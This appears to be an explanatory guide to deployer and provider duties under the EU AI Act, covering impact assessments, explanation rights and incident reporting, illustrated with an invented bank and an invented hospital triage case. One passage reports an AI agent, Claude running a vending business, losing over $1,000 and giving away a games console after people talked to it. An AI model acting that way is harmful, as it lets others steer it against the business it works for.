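Police who search recorded footage for a suspect's face need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may never make a decision with adverse legal effects solely because the system found a match.

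### How the instructions set the workload

Article 26 is short because much of its content comes from the provider. Suppose the firm in Lyon receives 12,000 applications a year and a recruiter needs ten minutes to read one. Its workload then depends on a sentence in the instructions for use:

| Provider's instruction | Applications to read | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Read every application before rejecting it | 12,000 | 2,000 |
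| Read those just below the mark (15% in this example) | 1,800 | 300 |
| Ensure suitable human oversight | The firm decides | Unknown |

The first instruction creates more work than one full-time employee can do, which may cancel out the saving that led the firm to buy the program. The third costs almost nothing to follow, at least in theory. The firm must still assign competent supervisors, but an inspector would struggle to prove that it had broken such a vague instruction.

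Providers have a reason to ask too little of customers in their instructions, which makes a product look cheaper to run, and a reason to ask too much, which moves responsibility to the customer. A customer that ignores the instructions breaks Article 26 even if the software works as designed. Article 9 restrains excessive demands a little by requiring providers to consider what their customers know. A provider that demands monthly statistical analyses from small restaurants has probably not done so. A deployer would do well to read the instructions before signing the contract and to budget for the staff they require.

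### The right to an explanation

A person can demand that the deployer explain certain decisions that affect them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, this right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as significantly, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

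Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. It could explain that the applicant scored 430 against a minimum of 450, that a short credit history and two recent loans counted most, and that no loan officer looked at the file. That explanation seems "clear and meaningful", as the article requires, whereas saying only that a system assessed the application and that the bank took the result into account does not. The bank can give the fuller explanation only if the system provides the main reasons for each score, so this is worth checking before buying.

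*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Article 86 does not entitle anyone to a new decision and sets no deadline for the reply.

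A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right in Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The GDPR version broadly concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so Article 86 should add most where a person makes the final decision with the help of a system's score. The AlgoSoc argument is weaker for these decisions, which are common in lending and recruitment.

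artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the amendment that postponed other sections did not change it. But like the rules on conformity assessment, Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover before December 2027. An applicant who invokes it today therefore has a doubtful claim, although a court could decide that its reference to the list in Annex III is enough for it to apply.

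### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights

The heaviest deployer duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private entities that provide public services, to carry one out for nearly all Annex III systems. Any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, must also do so. Recital 96 describes private providers of public services as working in fields such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

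| Deployer and system | Assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private firm in Lyon, CV sorting | No | An ordinary private employer |
| City council, the same program | Yes | A public body |
| Bank, credit scoring | Yes | A use that Article 27 names |
| The same bank, CV sorting | No | Not a named use, unless the bank also provides a public service |
| Public waterworks, AI safety component in the water supply | No | Article 27 excludes critical infrastructure |
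| Public hospital, surgical robot | No | High-risk only by the product route |

A rejected applicant misses the same interview whether the council or the private firm used the program. The legislators based this distinction on who the deployer is, except for credit and insurance, where they based it on what the system does.

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on its own earlier assessment or on one made by the provider. If it later considers that any element of the assessment has changed, it must update the information, but Article 27 sets no fixed interval for checking.

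The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. It does not need the authority's approval, and there is no waiting period. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Deployers that are public authorities must also put a summary of their findings in the EU database, but a bank does not have to.

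### The Commission's draft template

The notification must include a completed questionnaire, which the AI Office must design. The Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft. The questions follow the order of Article 27. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must make an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's.

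Anyone can comment on the draft template until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try it on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

### The link to data protection

Many of the same organisations already make a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 26 requires deployers to use the provider's instructions for that assessment too. Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment would "complement" the data protection assessment. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that, since the 2026 amendment, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the new one.

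This should save work, since a bank, for example, doesn't need to describe its lending process twice. Combined forms already exist. The DPD en xarxa's Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* starts with one description of the project, then examines separately whether each assessment is necessary.

The danger is that the bank copies its privacy analysis and adds little about anything else. A data protection assessment is already supposed to consider other rights, but it often doesn't, according to a May 2026 note by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero for the Commission's research department. He found that assessors use data protection categories to justify their decisions, which obscures the reasoning about other rights (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

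### A bank assesses its credit scoring

Suppose a bank in Porto buys a system that scores applications for consumer loans. All the figures are invented. The bank expects 40,000 applications a year, and 30,000 of the applicants would repay. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six elements for the assessment, which the bank might complete like this:

| Element | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
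| Process in which it will use the system | The system scores each loan application; the bank refuses those below 450 |
| Period and frequency | Every working day for three years |
| People and groups affected | All applicants, particularly those with a short credit history, such as young adults and recent immigrants |
| Specific risks of harm | The system wrongly refuses people with a short credit history more often than others |
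| Human oversight | Loan officers review refusals in that group and can reverse them |
| Measures if the risks materialise | A complaints desk offers a second review; the head of lending can raise staffing or stop automatic refusals |

The third and fourth entries require most of the thought. The provider's instructions give a wrongful refusal rate of 5% for people with a long credit history and 12% for those with a short one. Of the 30,000 who would repay, 3,000 have a short history:

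- long history: 27,000 × 5% = 1,350 wrongful refusals
- short history: 3,000 × 12% = 360 wrongful refusals

In total, that is 1,710 people, or 5.7% of those who would repay. If the bank recorded only this overall rate, the system would look nearly as good for everyone as it is for the best-served group. At the 5% rate, 150 people with a short history would miss out on a loan they could have repaid, so the difference in rates means another 210 miss out every year.

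These rates are estimates, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The provider therefore has to test the system on past loans. That data leaves out people whom every lender turned away, and the true rate for them could be worse.

Suppose the system refuses 1,060 applicants with a short history each year, including the 360 wrongful refusals. At half an hour per file, reviewing all the refusals takes 530 hours. If the officers reverse half of the wrongful refusals, 180 remain, and the wrongful refusal rate falls from 12% to 6%. The officers will presumably also approve some loans that fail, and the bank must decide whether to accept those losses.

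The bank may also want to know whether the burden falls mainly on one ethnic group. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 4a has allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and must not give any other party access to it. The bank could therefore tell the provider what it found but could not send the underlying records. Article 4a does not require the bank to check for bias.

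If the bank later extends the system to mortgages, it must update the assessment because the affected groups and the stakes change. A bank that builds its own scoring system must also carry out the risk management that Article 9 requires of providers.

### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires the bank to identify specific risks of harm but contains no method for rating them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method. The note is advice for researchers who apply for EU funding and is expressly not official EU guidance. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), an article on the origins and content of the Article 27 duty, had already proposed elements of a model template.

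For each affected right, the assessor considers how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be, and how hard it would be to remedy. The assessor then gives each right its own level of low, medium, high or very high, without using a numerical score or averaging across rights. Rijo reports that an annex to the note gives credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as examples of uses that can affect consumer protection.

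The ban on averaging makes a real difference. Suppose the Porto bank rates non-discrimination as high, consumer protection as medium, and data protection and access to a remedy as low. If it turned the levels into numbers from 1 to 4, the average would be:

(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75

That is below medium, and the bank could lower it further by adding rights that the system barely affects. Under Mantelero's method, the rating for non-discrimination stays high, and the bank has to respond to it.

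The method still requires judgment. One assessor may consider a 12% wrongful refusal rate a medium likelihood of harm and another a high one, just as two providers can set different floors for the same hiring program. But a reader can see which right caused the concern and dispute its rating without having to break down a total score.

Deployers can already use a free desktop tool from the Catalan data protection authority to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. The tool rates four risk indicators for each affected right. A bank could use these ratings to work out its answers, but it will still have to submit the Commission's template.

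### What a bad result changes

Suppose the loan officers reverse almost nothing, and the bank expects the 12% rate to persist. Under Article 27, the bank must record the risk and the measures it would take if the harm occurred. It does not have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, as a provider must under Article 9. Article 27 does not expressly forbid the bank to go ahead, so it could start scoring applicants the day after it notifies the authority.

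Other rules may still stop the bank from using the system. If the refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group and the bank cannot justify them, it may be breaking discrimination law, and its own assessment would be evidence that it knew. The GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing if its assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. Article 26 of the AI Act also requires deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term. A bank that foresees such a risk would have to stop almost as soon as it started, so Articles 26 and 27 together come close to a ban in the worst cases. For a lesser but lasting disadvantage, such as the 210 additional refusals, the outcome depends much more on discrimination law than on the AI Act.

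### Is it a paper exercise?

Human rights bodies have worried from early on that deployers would treat the assessment as a form to fill in. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) urged the Commission to make clear that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations. It also called for assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or seek help, and for meaningful transparency and effective remedies. To address the same concern, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights have written a guide aimed at governance rather than formal compliance (CADE, *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*).

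Under Article 27, the organisation that wants to use the system carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment itself, with no threshold to meet and no one to approve the result. The sixth element of the assessment covers what the deployer will do once a risk has materialised, when someone has already been harmed, for example by losing a loan. The Act sets no specific EU-wide maximum fine for skipping the assessment. Deployers also don't have to involve affected people. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which proposes a participatory assessment, points out that stakeholder involvement is only a suggestion in recital 96. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, add that AI can have effects beyond the 23 rights the Act identifies, so a deployer that considers only those rights may miss some effects.

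Experience with data protection assessments also supports the critics. If Mantelero is right about these assessments, organisations have already narrowed one broad duty to the part they knew best.

One reply is that Article 27 sets only a minimum. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article on public-sector deployers, argues that national authorities may go further and examine fundamental rights more rigorously before a public body uses a system. Provider duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely. The argument is plausible for public bodies, over which governments already have other powers. It is less helpful to people who apply to private banks, and a bank could object that the Act generally bars member states from adding restrictions unless it expressly allows them.

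A second reply seems stronger. Before the assessment, the Porto bank might never have asked how the system treats people with a short credit history. Afterwards, an authority holds a document that records the 12% figure, the group it concerns and the promised review by loan officers. If complaints arrive, the authority can check whether the officers reviewed anything, and the bank can't claim it didn't know. This works only if authorities read what they receive and the template requires figures instead of general assurances. The consultation on the template therefore matters more than its technical subject suggests.

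### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the full set of provider duties, including risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment, without ever selling anything. Article 25 names three ways:

- **Own name.** The deployer puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The Porto bank might rebrand the scoring system as its own. A contract can allocate the obligations differently.
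- **Substantial modification.** The deployer changes a high-risk system in a way that requires a new conformity assessment. If the bank retrains the scoring model on its own customers, it may cross this line, unless the provider planned for such retraining.
- **New high-risk purpose.** The deployer changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that has a general office assistant rank job applicants is the obvious case.

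There seems to be a gap between the second and third rules. Suppose the firm in Lyon uses the unaltered CV program to choose which employees to dismiss. Dismissal is also a listed use, but the third rule does not apply because the program was already high-risk, and the second requires a change to the system itself. The firm would breach Article 26 by ignoring the instructions, but it would not clearly become a provider.

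When a deployer does become the provider, the original company ceases to be the provider of that specific system but has to help its successor. The 2026 amendment spelled out what this includes, where relevant:

1. technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
2. information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
3. targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

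The original company can still protect its trade secrets, and it owes no help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception makes sense, because a company that sells a tool for meeting notes should not have to support a customer's experiment in recruitment. But the employer with the office assistant must still write technical documentation for a model it cannot inspect, which is nearly impossible when the company that could explain the model has no duty to do so. In practice, a clear exclusion means that the employer should not use the assistant to rank applicants.

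The exception is carelessly drafted because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original company from its role as provider. Under a literal reading, a company that excluded high-risk uses would remain the provider, while one that allowed them would not. The rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documents, so the legislators almost certainly meant to lift only those duties.

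### Deployers of AI agents

Dividing duties between provider and deployer works best when the provider knows roughly what its product will do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this condition does not hold for AI agents, which pursue complex goals by taking actions themselves, with limited human oversight. They say the Act assumes that systems have clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the people involved.

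In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first version lost money. A later one, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but the episode illustrates how much an agent's behaviour can depend on where it is used and who can talk to it.

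Deployers control much of that setting, including which tools an agent can use, which accounts it can open and how much it can spend. Suppose two companies buy the same purchasing agent. One lets it read catalogues and draft orders for an employee to sign, and the other lets it pay suppliers up to €50,000 without approval. The second agent can do far more damage, but purchasing is not listed as a high-risk use, so neither company has high-risk duties. Both need only support their staff's AI literacy and meet any transparency duties that apply. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

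Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a problem of many hands. One company develops the model, another builds the agent, and a third connects the agent to its own email and bank account. The Act relies largely on providers to pass information down this chain, which they consider inadequate when responsibility is split this way. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each party knows. The builder of the purchasing agent may never learn about the €50,000 limit, and the company that set the limit can't see how the model learned to handle a persuasive supplier.

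The argument is weaker for agents in listed uses. A provider can restrict an agent's tools through design or in the instructions, and Article 26 then requires the deployer to respect the restriction. Oversight is harder. If a lending agent takes 400 steps to process an application, a loan officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which step went wrong, and checking every step may take as much work as processing the application without the agent.

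Outside the listed uses, a company that gives an agent too much power is still subject to contract, liability and data protection law, but these laws mostly take effect after the damage is done. The company's duties under the AI Act can change when the agent's purpose changes, but not when only its permissions do. The second company could raise the limit to €5 million without changing its duties under the Act, but it may become the provider of a high-risk system if it has the agent rank three applicants for a job in the purchasing department.

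## What must happen when a risk is found after release?

A provider's tests and a deployer's assessment can miss faults that appear only in daily use. The AI Act therefore requires providers, deployers and authorities to act in certain cases, ranging from a suspected problem with a system to a person's death.

In an invented case, a company in Munich sells triage software to 40 hospitals in five EU countries. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, a nurse enters the symptoms and the program suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the program is high-risk. The program ranks too many women who have a heart attack without chest pain as non-urgent, and one of them dies at a hospital in Utrecht.

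| Trigger | Who acts | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from use reveal a new or larger risk (Articles 9 and 72) | Provider | Analyse it and revise the risk management | None fixed |
| Reason to consider that use as instructed may present a risk (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority; suspend use | Without undue delay |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
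| Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act's rules (Article 20(1)) | Provider | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it; tell distributors and deployers | Immediately |
| The provider learns that the system presents a risk (Article 20(2)) | Provider | Investigate the causes; inform the authority | Immediately |
| Serious incident (Article 73(2)) | Provider | Report to the authority | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely; 15 days at most |
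| Death (Article 73(4)) | Provider | Report to the authority | As soon as it suspects a causal link; 10 days at most |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Article 73(3)) | Provider | Report to the authority | Immediately; 2 days at most |
| The authority receives a report (Article 73(8)) | Authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days |
| Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk (Article 79) | Authority | Evaluate it; if it breaks the rules, order correction, withdrawal or recall | The company has at most 15 working days to comply |
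| A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk (Article 82) | Authority | Order measures to remove the risk | The authority decides |

### Do these rules apply yet?

Articles 20 and 26 are in the postponed part of the Act, so they do not apply before 2 December 2027. The 2026 amendment did not change the starting date of the chapter containing Articles 72 to 82, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for incident reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, instead gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

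In December 2025, the Commission told national governments that duties outside the postponed sections may formally apply, but have no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. This reading appears in slides attached to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The slides concerned the proposed amendment, but the final version postponed the same three sections, so only the later dates matter in practice.

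For the same reason, authorities have not yet enforced the duties in the table for high-risk systems. No provider has had to report an incident with one, and nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will interpret the thresholds. However, Article 79 also covers systems that are not high-risk. An authority can already use it against an app that breaks one of the bans, because enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

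The exemption for systems already on the market also applies to these duties. If the Munich company had first sold its program in 2026 and not changed the design since, the death in Utrecht would not trigger any of the duties in the table. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a program that assigns hospital beds. The provider uses the findings in its risk management under Article 9, and a risk it once judged acceptable may turn out not to be.

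A provider can often see a problem that no single customer can. Suppose that, according to the instructions for use, the triage program ranks 4% of heart attacks without chest pain as non-urgent, but the true figure for women is 8%. The Utrecht hospital treats 25 women with these heart attacks in a quarter, so it should expect two wrong rankings instead of one, but it would see two or more about a quarter of the time even if the program worked as described. The 40 hospitals together treat 1,000 such women and should expect 80 wrong rankings instead of 40, a difference that chance could hardly explain.

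The provider can make this comparison only if the hospitals send it their figures. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". The provider would therefore benefit from a contract that specifies which figures each hospital sends and how often. Counts by sex and age group might be enough, without patients' names.

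The original Act gave the Commission the power to set a binding template for the monitoring plan in the technical documentation. Since the amendment, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. In the preamble published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the legislators argue that a voluntary template lets providers design monitoring to suit their organisation. That deadline is three months before the duties for listed uses begin, so a provider that waits for the template would have little time to negotiate with 40 hospitals.

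Article 72 does not specify which result should prompt a review, so a useful plan would set that threshold in advance. For example, the Munich company's plan could require its engineers to investigate whenever the error rate for any large group of patients exceeds 6%.

### How strong must a suspicion be?

A deployer must suspend a system when the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may result in it "presenting a risk". That term comes from EU market surveillance law and means that a product could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Every method of triage makes mistakes, so one wrong ranking by a triage system isn't enough in itself to require suspension.

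On Monday 22 January 2029, the Utrecht hospital checks its figures for the last quarter. The program ranked three of the 25 women as non-urgent, while the 4% figure in the instructions implies one. Even if that figure were right, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But Article 26(5) requires only a reason to think that there may be a risk, so a hospital that waits for the stronger evidence a researcher might want is probably waiting too long.

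A very low threshold doesn't work either. If the hospital checked twelve groups of patients of similar size every quarter, it could expect about one alarm of this strength each quarter even if nothing was wrong, and it would keep switching the program off. The Act does not specify where between these extremes the duty begins. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these may clarify the threshold.

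Until then, it would be sensible for the hospital to tell the provider about the three cases immediately under its ordinary monitoring duty, which does not require suspension, and ask for the combined figures from all 40 hospitals. It can also have a nurse reassess every woman with possible heart symptoms. If the provider confirms a rate of 8%, the hospital has a much stronger reason to suspend.

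The duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when the program is used according to its instructions. If nurses had been leaving required fields blank, the hospital would first have to correct its own practice. A hospital that cannot tell whether the program or its own practice is at fault should treat the program as suspect, because patients are in danger either way.

### When stopping is dangerous too

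Article 26(5) contains no exception for cases where suspension would do harm. If the emergency department sees 200 patients a day and manual triage takes three minutes longer per patient, suspension adds ten hours of nursing work a day. All patients may then wait longer, including the women the suspension is meant to protect.

The deployer must suspend "the use of that system", so the hospital would have a weak argument for suspending only the part that fails and still using the program for broken bones and cuts. It has a better argument from the definition of risk, because whether a danger is "reasonable and acceptable" depends partly on the alternative. If switching off the program on the night of a train crash would kill more people than leaving it on, the hospital might not have to switch it off until the emergency is over. This argument fails on an ordinary day when trained nurses can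 take over.

Hospitals can avoid most of this problem by preparing for it. A department that practises manual triage every month could suspend the program within the hour. A public hospital must in any case plan for such a failure in its fundamental rights impact assessment, and update the assessment whenever anything it covers changes.

### What the provider must put right

Article 20 requires providers to act in two cases. First, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes customers' existing systems out of service. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and its EU representative. Second, if the system poses a risk in the same sense as for deployers, the provider must immediately investigate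 the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authority and any notified body that certified the system.

The article does not expressly require the provider to correct a system that presents a risk but complies with the Act. This gap is probably small, because Article 9 requires the provider to keep the remaining risk acceptable throughout the system's life. A provider that discovers an unacceptable risk and does nothing about it will soon be in breach.

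Because the software is delivered over the internet, the Munich company can disable it in all 40 hospitals within minutes, which few manufacturers of physical products could do. This stops the wrong rankings, but it also forces every hospital into manual triage at once, perhaps in the middle of a night shift. Article 20 requires "appropriate" action, which leaves room for the company to warn the hospitals first and disable the software a few hours later. Relying on a warning alone for several weeks would be hard to justify.

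### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss does not count as a serious incident.

The Act required the Commission to issue reporting guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a reposted notice, lists the final guidance among the texts planned for 2026, but the Commission had not published it by early December.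 The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of further examples, and it predates the amendment.

Under the draft's causation test, an incident or malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have occurred in that form without it. An indirect link is enough. In one example, which is close to the Utrecht case, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by the system's users. A nurse's trust in a wrong ranking is hardly unexpected, so the fact that the nurse could have overruled the program would not seem enough for a provider to rely on this exclusion.

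The draft's test may be too demanding for deaths. In one passage, the European Commission treats a causal link as likely only if the harm would probably not have occurred otherwise. If doctors believe that prompt treatment would have given the woman a 40% chance of survival, her death fails that test. But Article 73(4) requires a provider to report a death as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. A 40% chance of survival seems more than enough reason to suspect one, so a prudent provider would report the death.

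The thresholds for other harms vary in precision:

- **Health.** Serious harm includes a life-threatening injury, an impairment of a body function even if temporary, and a longer stay in hospital.
- **Property.** The damage must leave the property unusable for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.
- **Infrastructure.** The disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, as when a substation needs years to replace. A power cut that ends the next morning would not normally qualify.
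- **Fundamental rights.** Only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale are reportable.

The last threshold is the Commission's own addition. Article 3(49) does not use the words "serious" or "large scale" for rights breaches. The Commission reasonably wants to keep authorities from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but the draft is inconsistent, because elsewhere it gives a single wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm from an AI system.

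The two-day limit for infrastructure may also cover much less than it appears to. If the provider of a listed system is already subject to equivalent reporting rules in other EU law, Article 73(9) requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this restriction to all listed infrastructure systems because operators of electricity and water networks have such rules. But the article refers to rules that bind the provider. A software company that sells a control system to a waterworks may not be bound by the waterworks' reporting rules. In that case, under the Act's wording, it should still have to report a destroyed pumping station within two days.

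### The Utrecht case, day by day

The dates below assume that the program first went on sale in October 2028 and, for now, that it isn't a medical device. EU time limits normally exclude the day of the event.

| Date in 2029 | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| Monday 22 January | The hospital finds three wrong rankings among 25 women and tells the provider. |
| Friday 2 February | A 58-year-old woman whom the program ranked as non-urgent dies of a heart attack after a three-hour wait. |
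| Monday 5 February | Doctors who review the case conclude that the ranking probably delayed her treatment. The hospital must immediately inform the provider, then any distributor and the Dutch authority. It must also suspend the program. |
| Tuesday 6 February | The provider reads the message. It must start investigating, decide whether to correct or disable the program, and tell the other 39 hospitals what it is doing. |
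| Friday 9 February | The provider sends the Dutch authority a first, incomplete report. |
| Thursday 15 February | The ten days for reporting a death end, counted from the hospital's finding. |
| Friday 16 February | The authority's seven days for taking appropriate measures end. |
| Monday 5 March | The authority finds that the program breaks the Act's rules and orders the provider to correct it. |
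| Monday 26 March | The longest period the authority could have set, 15 working days, ends. |

The hospital must inform the provider "immediately", which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not reply within another 24 hours, the Commission considers it unreachable, and the hospital takes on the provider's reporting duties. The hospital can describe the death and send its logs, but it can't investigate the model because it has no access to it.

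The ten days might run from a different date. Under Article 73(4), the period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If the hospital's knowledge on 5 February counts, the last day is 15 February. If only the provider's knowledge counts, as one passage of the draft suggests, the last day is 16 February. An authority might also argue that the hospital should have made the connection on the day of the death, which would make the last day 12 February. The provider's report of 9 February is in time on all three readings, although it should have come earlier if the provider suspected a link on 6 February.

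Even 9 February could be too late if the incident is also a "widespread infringement". That term covers breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several member states, for example when the same company commits the same breach in at least three of them at the same time. The Munich company knows that hospitals in five countries use the same version, and the draft lists public health as a collective interest. If under-ranking women breaches EU law, the report was due on 7 or 8 February. A provider with customers in several countries should therefore send a first report within two days and add the details later, as Article 73(5) allows.

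The provider may also have to inform the authorities before it repairs the system. Suppose its engineers can release an update on 6 February that gives more weight to nausea and jaw pain. Article 73(6) forbids the provider to carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. Read literally, this covers investigations and not repairs, but the draft includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so it can send the authority a short message, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and release the update the same day.

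### If the program is a medical device

Software that helps staff decide how to treat patients will often be a medical device under EU law. Article 73(10) then limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights. A death is reported to the authorities under medical device law, which also sets a ten-day limit. Medical device law may also replace the procedures in Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act where it offers equivalent protection.

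The provider must still decide whether the program has breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to services, so there is a case for reporting. The provider could argue that three wrong rankings and one death at a single hospital are not "large scale" as the draft uses the term. But across all 40 hospitals, about 80 women a quarter receive the wrong ranking, roughly 40 more than the instructions suggest, which weakens that argument.

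If the program had under-ranked elderly people instead, the provider would find it harder to identify the obligation it had breached, because EU legislation on age discrimination mainly covers employment. The AI Act might not require a report, even though the patients' injuries would be just as bad.

### What an authority can order

An authority that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. These can include withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk. Seven days may be too short to find out why a program misjudges certain patients, so the first measure will often have to be temporary. The authority must also notify the Commission of the incident immediately, even if it takes no action. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the bodies that protect them, such as the national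 equality body.

Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to consider a risk, even if no one has reported it, and must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. As under Article 80, the order covers all affected systems the company has supplied in the EU, so an order from the Dutch authority also protects patients in Austria.

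A company that does not comply in time faces a fine, and the authority must provisionally restrict the system or remove it from the national market. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also take appropriate restrictive measures. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

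Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Suppose the Munich company tested its program on representative data, disclosed the results for women and followed every applicable standard. But the hospitals' nurses write shorter symptom notes than those in the test data, and the program performs worse on short notes. Even if the authority finds no breach, it can require the company to remove the risk and set a deadline for doing so. It must first consult the relevant fundamental rights body, and the Commission later reviews whether the measure was justified.

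Because of this power, following a harmonised standard does not guarantee that a provider's product stays on the market. Without it, an authority would have to wait for legislators or standards bodies to change the rules while a system injured people. That would be worse than making compliance less predictable, which providers may object to.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

For some systems, the AI Office takes the place of the national authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendment, sets out two groups:

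- Systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both. A chatbot that a company builds on its own language model is the typical case.
- Systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the EU has designated because it has at least 45 million monthly users there.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If the Munich company had built the triage program on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it, unless the program was a medical device.

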